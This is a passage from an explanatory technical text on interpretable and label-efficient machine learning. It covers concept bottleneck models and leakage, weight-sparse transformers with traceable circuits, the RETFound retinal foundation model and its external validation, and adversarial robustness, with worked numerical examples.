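where σ_Y² is the noise in the grades and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. Take 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs. If the concepts have a tenth of the noise of the grades, the ratio is at most 0.1. If they are equally noisy, the limit is about 0.5, so a developer gets much less in return for the extra labels.

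The bird collection records 312 noisy attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million entries. Koh and colleagues selected 112 of the attributes and gave every bird of a species the same values, decided by majority vote. Using these concepts reduced the number of training images needed for the bird task only slightly, if at all.

The extra labels did make the bird models more robust in one test. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicted colour poorly. An error rate of 48% is still very high. The protection would also disappear if a shortcut predicted both the concepts and the label. For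 example, if most X-rays with bone spurs came from one hospital, g could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the spurs.

### Concepts from other models

Developers can avoid labelling concepts by hand if other models supply them. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class and, for most datasets, things often seen around it and broader categories. They then removed phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or apparently absent from the training images.

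To connect the remaining phrases to images, they used CLIP, a network trained on images and text that can score how well a phrase matches an image. Each concept unit is a weighted sum of an existing network's features. Training adjusts the weights so that the unit's values across the training images follow CLIP's scores for the phrase. To give strong matches the most weight, the measure of agreement standardises both sets of values and cubes them, so an image 2 standard deviations above average counts as 8 and one 0.5 above average counts as 0.125. The researchers dropped any concept whose unit did not follow CLIP's scores closely enough, then trained a linear final layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

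The resulting model classified 72.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, and 74.3% of the bird photographs, compared with 76.7%. Nobody labelled concepts for it, although people still had to supply the classes. The concept labels are only as good as CLIP's accuracy on the subject, which is a concern in medicine. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used a similar procedure with a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

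A language model may also propose concepts that no image could show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among generated concepts for skin lesions. Their method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, instead takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

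1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, to separate them into features.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask it to name the concept.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. Train a concept layer on these labels, and a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concepts.

The researchers train new units for the named concepts because an autoencoder's features may not match the names given to them. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or $44 for the 278 bird concepts and about $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

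De Santis and colleagues compared methods after making their explanations equally concise. For each prediction, they multiplied every concept's value by its weight, ignored the signs, and counted the fewest concepts needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions were 5, 3, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the count would be three. They then adjusted the final layers until this count averaged five. Individual predictions can therefore have a higher count, and the remaining concepts can still have small effects, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a restriction to five concepts for each prediction.

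| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free model | Concepts from the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The new method came within three to seven percentage points of the ordinary network. The label-free model did much worse than in its original evaluation, probably because each prediction could use far fewer concepts.

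The explanations can help find mistakes. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a skin cancer because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. However, GPT-4.1 also provided the labels for testing the concepts, so a high concept score shows agreement with GPT-4.1, not necessarily with a dermatologist.

Concept bottlenecks may work with fewer concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to correct cases where the bottleneck still disagrees with a black-box model. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it reports using fewer concepts than other methods that need no hand-made labels, with accuracy close to the black box's.

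### Leakage

All these explanations depend on a concept's value meaning what its name suggests. Suppose a network gives the following probabilities of a bone spur for X-rays from two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Spur | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| No spur | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If we count every value above 0.5 as a spur, all four answers are right. But a second stage with a few hidden units can also infer the hospital from the exact value and use the hospital to predict the grade. The explanation would still mention only bone spurs. Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats it as a form of shortcut learning.

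Leakage is easiest to demonstrate with concepts that should not help predict the class. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) labelled images of handwritten digits with such concepts. A second stage that received the concept probabilities still predicted the class well, but when it received only yes or no for each concept, its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

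Another test replaces the concepts with random words. De Santis and colleagues did this with VLG-CBM, which labels concepts using an object detector. The model still identified birds about as accurately as the ordinary network while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. VLG-CBM normally assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. If a unit learns to respond to one species, calling it "curved beak" or a random word has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers labelled each concept across all the photographs.

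A large bottleneck can leak even without such labels. Take a layer with two activations, a1 and a2, and two concept units that are arbitrary mixtures of them:

c1 = a1 + a2
c2 = a1 − a2

Suppose two concept units compute c1 = a1 + a2 and c2 = a1 − a2 from the activations a1 and a2. A linear final layer can recover a1 as (c1 + c2)/2 and a2 as (c1 − c2)/2, so it can do whatever the original network did, regardless of what we name c1 and c2. The same is usually true of random mixtures when there are at least as many concept units as activations. Recovering the activations requires combining many concepts, so limiting the number used per prediction makes it harder. In De Santis's method, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when about three to five concepts explained a prediction. With ten or more, accuracy was about the same, which suggests that much of it then came from leakage,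 meaning information that passes through the concept units regardless of their names.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to see which parts of an image a model relied on to predict each concept. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own, but in Koh's data every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can get "leg color" right by recognising the species, even in a photograph that hides the legs.

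### Reducing leakage

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but it does not remove all leakage. Ten yes-or-no findings can form 1,024 patterns, and a network could use patterns that never occur in real knees to pass on other information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concludes that leakage may be an issue whatever form the concepts take.

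Independent training addresses leakage more directly, because the second stage learns from recorded concept values, which contain no hidden extra information for it to use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* finds that this may be the only version that meets its criteria. On Koh's bird dataset, independent training had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, so some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage.

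Concept whitening, which Rudin and two colleagues proposed in 2020, transforms a layer's activations so that they are uncorrelated, then rotates them so that each chosen concept lines up with one unit. Unlike a bottleneck, the layer can also keep units with no assigned concept. *Promises and Pitfalls* shows that information can still leak, because uncorrelated units can depend on each other. For example, if one unit is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second.

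Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, to improve accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the extra numbers tend to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the additional information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. The scores, from a single seed, were 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts, which shows that low leakage does not guarantee a useful explanation.

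Leakage can also be a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. Developers could treat leaked information as a reason to look for a missing concept, an idea *Promises and Pitfalls* was already exploring. Leakage could also undermine attempts to delete concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to filter out concepts that describe shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph. The list then looks better, but information about the background could still leak through the remaining concepts.

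Even without leakage, a doctor could read only the final layer. The network that predicts the concepts is still a black box, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge. The doctor can check whether there is a bone spur, but not how the network decided there was one.

### A language model with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow by training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

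In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from every number in the residual stream, so the model can spread a concept across hundreds of those numbers. A neuron with few connections can't read a concept spread that widely, so training favours storing each concept in one or a few places. The method needs no concept labels, because the training target is the next token, which comes from the code itself.

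To measure whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons, other units, and their connections) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. They required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. When a sparse model and an ordinary one predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

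One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Nine layers or so later, an attention head looks back over the text. Attention gives each earlier token a key and a value, compares the keys with a query from the current token, and averages the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys match. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
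3. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. A positive result makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

Suppose, for illustration, that the query times the key is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for each of four other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to these products, so the opening quote gets 403/(403 + 4), or 99%, of the weight. If its value is −1 and the other values are 0, the weighted sum is −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single quote.

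The circuit does the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is frozen, and the model does badly without the circuit, which is good evidence for the explanation on this task. The explanation doesn't cover everything these units do, because the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the four main units and the rest of the model. Some of the units also respond to other things in ordinary code.

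### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood the model. A nested Python list needs two closing brackets at the end, while a simple list needs one. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so if the explanation is right, the model should treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. They could also make the model treat a simple list as nested by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it.

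The researchers traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The circuits also fall short of a stricter test, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant unit's value with any value it takes when the model processes ordinary code, instead of with its average.

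### The price in computing

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to the hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. The scattered nonzero weights in a sparse model do not form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

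For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and leading language models are vastly larger.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They linked the two with "bridges", small learned functions that translate each layer's activations in one model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.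 They suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

If the neurons of ordinary language models are already mostly readable, as Cammarata argues, the main benefit of sparse weights may be that they make the connections readable too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in several models, including one of OpenAI's sparse transformers, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. It adds that a large share of all the weights in a sparse model can be explained if the zeros are included, since a zero connects nothing. This is true but easy to achieve, because 99.9% of the weights in OpenAI's sparsest models are zero and would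 count as explained even if nobody understood the rest.

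## Retinal disease detection trained mostly on unlabelled images

Concept bottlenecks make a network easier to understand, but they can need many more labels, such as the eleven per image for the knee X-rays. Self-supervised learning can reduce the number of labels needed. A network first trains on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves, and then learns a diagnosis from a smaller labelled set. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, used this approach to build RETFound, a foundation model for images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on a great deal of data and then adapt to many tasks.

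Eye clinics produce huge numbers of retinal images, but labelling them takes specialists' time. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels, has a five-stage scale, and graders can disagree about the stage. A panel of three retina specialists settled the grades for one public collection, MESSIDOR-2. In *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, three ophthalmologists labelled each image separately, and a senior specialist helped to settle disagreements. The study's 9,450 training and test images required at least 28,350 readings, which would take about 470 hours at one minute each.

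### Filling in the hidden patches

RETFound's developers used 904,170 colour photographs of the retina and 736,442 scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. They trained a separate model for each type of image, starting from a network that had already learned from 1.4 million natural images in the same way. The method is called a masked autoencoder. For a photograph, it works as follows:

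1. Divide the image into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels and hide 75% of them at random, which leaves 49.
2. Pass the visible patches through the encoder, a large transformer that turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, its features. Attention lets the features of one patch depend on the others.
3. Add a placeholder for each hidden patch, and pass the features and placeholders through the decoder, a smaller transformer that predicts the missing pixels.
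4. Compare the prediction with the real image, and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the error.

For OCT scans, the developers hid 85% of the patches. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* gives the loss as the mean squared error. In the standard version of the method, this covers only the hidden patches:

loss = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the true value of a hidden pixel, x̂ᵢ is the predicted value and n is the number of hidden pixels.

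Suppose a dark blood vessel covers a quarter of a hidden patch. The vessel has a brightness of 0.2 and the background 0.6. Without any information about the vessel, the decoder can predict the average, 0.5, everywhere, for a loss of 0.03. Drawing the vessel in exactly the right place reduces the loss to 0, but drawing it where it does not overlap the real one raises the loss to 0.08. Training therefore favours drawing a vessel only when the visible patches indicate where it runs, which requires features that represent nearby vessels. RETFound could reconstruct large vessels and the optic nerve from a quarter of the image.

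After pretraining, the developers replace the decoder with a small classifier, then fine-tune the encoder and classifier on labelled images. Pretraining took two weeks on eight powerful processors, while fine-tuning takes about 70 minutes per 1,000 images on a single cheaper one.

### Comparing images instead of completing them

Contrastive learning is another way to make a task from unlabelled images. The developer makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. For a copy a whose partner is b, a common loss is

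loss = −ln( e^(s(a,b)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(a,k)/τ) )

where the sum covers b and the other images in the batch. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a hyperparameter.

With τ = 0.5 and two other images whose similarities to a are 0.1 and −0.2, the loss is 0.71 when the partner's similarity to a is 0.3. It falls to 0.27 if training raises that similarity to 0.9.

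The choice of alterations affects what the encoder learns to ignore. If the copies differ in colour, it learns to ignore colour. This helps when colour depends on the camera, but could make the encoder miss a disease that turns part of the retina pale. Masked reconstruction has the opposite weakness, because the decoder has to reproduce colour whatever its cause.

Zhou's team also tried four alternatives, which they group together as contrastive. Masked reconstruction did better on most tasks, but they advise caution because the networks and hyperparameters also differed. The team's later version, RETFound-DINOv2, uses self-distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of another. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RETFound-DINOv2 had an average AUC of 0.830 across ten tasks,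 compared with 0.809 for the masked version. But it also started from a model trained on about 142 million natural images, so the gain may not come from self-distillation.

A result from learning theory suggests why such features reduce the need for labels. Suppose there are N possible rules for making a diagnosis, and one of them is always right. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with n random labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule out all such rules with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

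n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error rate of 10% and δ = 5%, about 7,000 labels are enough to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and about 100 are enough for 2¹⁰. If the features already represent vessels and bleeding, a simple rule may be enough for the diagnosis, and there are far fewer simple rules than complicated ones. This is only approximate, because fine-tuning also changes the encoder. It also assumes that some simple rule is good, which depends on whether the encoder had to learn the features that matter for the disease during pretraining.

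### How many labels RETFound saved

Zhou and colleagues compared RETFound with three networks of the same design. One had ordinary pretraining, on 14 million labelled natural images. The other two had self-supervised pretraining, one on natural images alone and the other on retinal images alone. RETFound did best on most tasks. For example, it predicted whether patients with wet macular degeneration (a disease of the central retina) in one eye would develop it in the other within a year with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.830 for the network with ordinary pretraining.

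The team also used RETFound to predict diseases elsewhere in the body, since the retina's blood vessels and nerve tissue can show signs of them. RETFound needed only 10% of the labelled training data to beat the other models at predicting heart failure and heart attacks within three years. It needed more for diabetic retinopathy, which specialists have to grade by eye. On two collections of these images, it took about 45% and 50% of the labelled data to match the other models.

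*Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a review, describes a larger reduction in the labels needed with contrastive learning. A Google model called REMEDIS needed 93% fewer labels than a fully supervised approach to detect swelling of the central retina in images from a different device and population. However, its pretraining began with 300 million labelled natural images.

The 2025 study by Zhou's team gives averages for RETFound and for DINOv2 and DINOv3, two general image models that Meta trained on unlabelled natural images.

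| Model | AUC with 10% of the training data | AUC with all of it | Share of the advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound-DINOv2 | 0.720 | 0.830 | 67% |
| DINOv3 (large) | 0.728 | 0.816 | 72% |
| RETFound (masked) | 0.701 | 0.809 | 65% |
| DINOv2 (giant) | 0.705 | 0.800 | 68% |

With a tenth of the data, the models kept an average of 87–89% of their performance, as the table shows. Zhou and colleagues report over 90%, which is true of some tasks. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, as in the last column, the models lost about a third of what they had gained from the full data. DINOv3, which had no retinal pretraining, did slightly better than either version of RETFound with few labels.

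### Results at other hospitals

RETFound's scores fell on outside data. When the 2023 team fine-tuned it on retinopathy images from India and tested it on MESSIDOR-2, a French dataset, its AUC was 0.738, compared with 0.884 when they fine-tuned it on MESSIDOR-2 itself. For predicting strokes, its AUC fell from 0.754 on data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to about 0.59 on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. RETFound still did better than the comparison models in most outside tests, so retinal pretraining helped, but a good score at Moorfields was not a reliable guide to performance elsewhere.

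The published error bars also need careful reading. For heart failure, the 2023 paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.792 to 0.797, based on five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. This interval reflects variation between runs but not the choice of test patients. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same score for this task, 0.796, but with an interval of 0.767 to 0.827, which is twelve times as wide.

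### General models and smaller networks

Several groups have since tested whether retinal pretraining is worth the effort, but not all of them are fully independent. Yukun Zhou and Pearse Keane, who helped develop RETFound, also co-wrote three of the main comparisons.

One of these is the study by Hou and colleagues, who fine-tuned DINOv2 with the procedure from the original RETFound experiments.

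| Task | RETFound | Best DINOv2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy (APTOS-2019) | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Several eye diseases (Retina) | 0.846 | 0.892 |
| Glaucoma (Glaucoma Fundus) | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| Heart failure within three years | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Heart attack within three years | 0.732 | 0.711 |
| Stroke within three years | 0.754 | 0.714 |

The general model was better at detecting eye diseases, while RETFound was better at predicting diseases of the heart and blood vessels. The results were broadly similar with 10% of the labels. The gap for heart attacks was small relative to the uncertainty (RETFound's interval ran from 0.663 to 0.805), but RETFound also did better for all three diseases in UK Biobank.

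The likely reason is that many eye diseases cause visible changes, such as bleeding or yellowish deposits, whose edges and colours a network can learn to detect from photographs of any kind. Signs of heart disease are probably subtler, so training on many retinal images helps. The 2023 results fit this explanation. Among the three models compared with RETFound, the one trained on labelled natural images generally did best on eye diseases, and the one trained only on retinal images did best on diseases elsewhere in the body.

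Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective*, which compared RETFound with conventional networks pretrained on labelled natural images. The conventional networks detected eye diseases about as well as RETFound when given full datasets. With small datasets, ResNet50, an older convolutional network, did worse than RETFound on diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, but SwinV2, a newer transformer, still did about as well.

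RETFound's advantage was clearer for diseases elsewhere in the body. With only 100 labelled images, half of them from patients with the disease, its AUC for high blood pressure was 0.705, compared with 0.648 for SwinV2 and 0.634 for ResNet50. For diabetes, its AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.580 for SwinV2 and 0.612 for ResNet50. An AUC of 0.648 is still too low to be much use for diagnosis, so 100 labels were not enough for diabetes, even with the most label-efficient of the three models.

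Some much smaller networks also do well when labels are plentiful. *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2026) compares RETFound, which has 303 million parameters, with general networks that have as few as 23 million. RETFound-DINOv2 graded diabetic retinopathy correctly 71.15% of the time, and the best small network 69.61%. On OCT scans, the small networks were slightly ahead. For swelling of the central retina, an earlier version of the study, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), reports 99.24% for the best small network and 99.06% for RETFound, a difference of about one image. The glaucoma result is unclear because RETFound is first in one table of the 2026 paper, but a small network is first in the text.

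This benchmark used one random seed, did not test the models on outside data, and reported each model's best validation score during training. It also used all the labels, so it cannot show which model needs fewer labels. It is still reasonable evidence that a clinic with thousands of labelled images should try a small general network first.

The 2025 comparison by Zhou's team is more favourable to specialised pretraining. RETFound-DINOv2 had the highest average across eye diseases and diseases elsewhere in the body, 0.014 above DINOv3. But the team fine-tuned every model with the same settings, taken from RETFound, and shared settings can favour one model over another, as in the optimizer comparisons. The largest DINOv3 model they tested averaged only 0.605, while the smallest averaged 0.801. The team did not investigate why, but the learning rate may not have suited the larger model.

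A recent result against RETFound has the opposite problem. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned RETFound once, with its default settings, and compared it with a vote of three convolutional networks. RETFound's accuracy was 9 to 10 percentage points lower on two outside collections. On a third, for glaucoma, its AUC of 0.816 was close to the vote's 0.807, but at the cut-off chosen in advance it detected 98.8% of glaucoma cases and correctly cleared only 8.1% of the other eyes. RETFound therefore ranked the patients fairly well, but a clinic using that cut-off would have referred almost everyone. The pneumonia networks' probabilities were also badly scaled at a new hospital. Fixing the cut-off requires some labelled images from the new clinic.

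The evidence for pretraining on retinal images is therefore strongest for diseases elsewhere in the body, especially when the training data include few patients with the disease. For common eye diseases, a good general model is often as accurate, though retinal pretraining may help slightly in distinguishing similar stages.

### Fewer labels, but more data

RETFound can learn a task from 100 labelled photographs, but only after training on 904,170 unlabelled ones. It needs fewer labels than a conventional network, but not less data. As with the language models that improved after training on one mathematics problem, most of the learning happened during the earlier training.

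Labels are usually scarce because specialists are scarce, whereas large collections of images are often available only to big institutions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and released RETFound so that others could fine-tune it without access to the images it was trained on. But a hospital that wants a similar model for a rare type of scan may have neither the images nor the labels.

Retinal models can be trained on very different amounts of unlabelled data. According to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, RETFound-Green, another retinal model, used only about 75,000 images. RETFound's developers want to use more data. In The Ophthalmologist's *RETFound Revolution*, they mention more than 20 million further images at Moorfields and plans for a much larger model.

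Labels also differ in how hard they are to get. The general networks that matched RETFound on eye diseases had often learned from millions of labels, but these named animals and objects, which people can identify without medical training. The labels for heart attacks came from hospital records, so nobody had to grade the retinal images, but such labels are scarce because researchers have to wait for patients to fall ill. Of 186,651 Moorfields patients with linked hospital records, only 819 had a suitable image from the year before wet macular degeneration spread to their second eye. Pretraining can help developers learn more from these few patients.

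### Biases without labels

Unlabelled images can still be unrepresentative. About 90% of the photographs in RETFound's retinal pretraining came from patients with diabetes at Moorfields, whose average age was 64.5. The recorded ethnicity of 62% of these patients was "other" or "not stated", so it is hard to check which ethnic groups the model learned from. Yew and colleagues found that after RETFound was fine-tuned on data from Singapore, its scores for diseases elsewhere in the body fell considerably on data from Beijing and Britain. The conventional networks' scores also fell, so pretraining on a million retinal images did not remove the problem.

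Pretraining could also make shortcuts easier to learn. The camera affects the colour and sharpness of every hidden patch, so features that identify the camera reduce the reconstruction loss. If most of the labelled patients with a disease were photographed with one camera, the classifier can use those features to predict the disease.

With very few labels, a model can also rely on features that match the labels by chance. Suppose each of the encoder's 1,024 features is either high or low in each image, independently and with equal probability, and is unrelated to the disease. With ten labelled images, a given feature matches the labels perfectly, or is exactly reversed, with a probability of 2/2¹⁰, so we would expect about two of the 1,024 to look like perfect predictors. With 20 images, the expected number is only 0.002. Real features are neither independent nor binary, but such coincidences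 are still more likely in a small training set.

Zhou and colleagues tested one possible shortcut, the patient's age. They compared the same group of heart attack patients, whose average age was 72.1, with control groups of different ages. When the controls were 5.3 years younger on average, a simple formula that used only age had an AUC of 0.63, outperforming both networks pretrained only on natural images. RETFound's score stayed stable as the age gap shrank, which is good evidence that it was not relying mainly on age. The test does not rule out other differences between the groups, such as smoking.

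### What still needs a person

Self-supervised learning does not make a network easier to understand. The 2023 team used a saliency method, which highlighted bleeding and deposits for diabetic retinopathy, and the optic nerve for some diseases elsewhere in the body. These areas are plausible, but the optic nerve is visible in most retinal photographs whether or not the patient is ill. As with the chest X-rays, a saliency map that highlights the expected area does not show what the network computed from that area.

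A developer can simplify the last step by leaving the encoder unchanged and training only a weighted sum of its features. In the 2025 study, this took less computation but lowered the average AUC from 0.800–0.830 to 0.761–0.787. The weights also explain little, because the features have no names. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (2026) contrasts RETFound, which classified 38 of 45 images correctly, with a method that outlines the blood vessels and then measures them. Unlike RETFound's features, these explicit measurements let a researcher follow how a mistake in the outline changes the final decision.

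Zhou's team also compared the features of 250 images. The average similarity between images was 0.975 for the masked version of RETFound and 0.798 for RETFound-DINOv2, and the team suggests that the lower similarity helped RETFound-DINOv2 separate patients. This is weak evidence, because adding the same large vector to every image's features would raise their similarity without removing information, and a classifier could cancel the addition with its bias.

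The method reduces only the number of labels needed for training; testing still requires labels. The 2023 team generally put 55% of patients in the training set, 15% in the validation set (used to choose which version of the model to keep) and 30% in the test set. Training on a tenth of the training set therefore uses labels for 5.5% of the patients, while testing uses labels for 30%.

Suppose a clinic expects a model to detect about 90% of diseased eyes. To measure the actual share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138 diseased eyes. If 5% of eyes have the disease, the clinic has to label nearly 2,800 randomly chosen images to find that many. Checking two ethnic groups separately would roughly double the number of images. The labels also have to be accurate, and *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal models, identifies noisy labels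 and differences between datasets as particular difficulties in this field. If specialists mislabel 10% of the test images in a yes-or-no task, even a perfect model will appear to be wrong about 10% of them.

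## Using unlabelled images to make classifiers robust

RETFound learned from unlabelled images before labelled ones. Researchers can also use unlabelled images after a classifier has learned its task, to make it harder to fool. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which means staying accurate when somebody alters the input to cause an error, from robustness to natural changes, such as noise in poor light. Research on using unlabelled images for robustness mostly concerns the adversarial kind. Much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.

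### Adversarial examples

A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that a network misclassifies. In the usual test, each number may change by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the range from dark to bright.

Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a linear classifier calculates a score w·x and answers "cat" if it is positive. To lower the score, an attacker reduces every number that has a positive weight by ε and increases every number that has a negative weight by ε. The score falls by

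ε · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wd|)

If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, an adversarial change to a CIFAR-10 image can move the score by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.17.

For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels and repeats a small step of size α:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∂L/∂x))

Here "clip" moves any number that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. Adversarial training uses the same attack during training. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of

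max L(x′, y), over all x′ within ε of x

so the inner step finds the most damaging version of each image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. It classified almost all the altered training images correctly, but only 47% of the altered test images. It classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. The network had enough capacity to resist attacks, but its resistance did not carry over to new images.

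### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple case in which they could calculate how many examples each kind of accuracy requires. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example is

x = y·μ + noise

where μ is a fixed list of d numbers, unknown to the learner. The noise in each number is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. They assume that the length of μ is about √d, so a typical entry is about 1, and that σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). With this much noise, one labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights.

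With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of μ equal to 1, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. For a new example from class 1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise raises the average absolute value from 1 to about 4, so the attack can lower the score by slightly more than its average. Averaging several labelled examples reduces the noise.

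| Labelled examples | Average score | Reduction by the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | about 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | about 93% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | over 99.9% |

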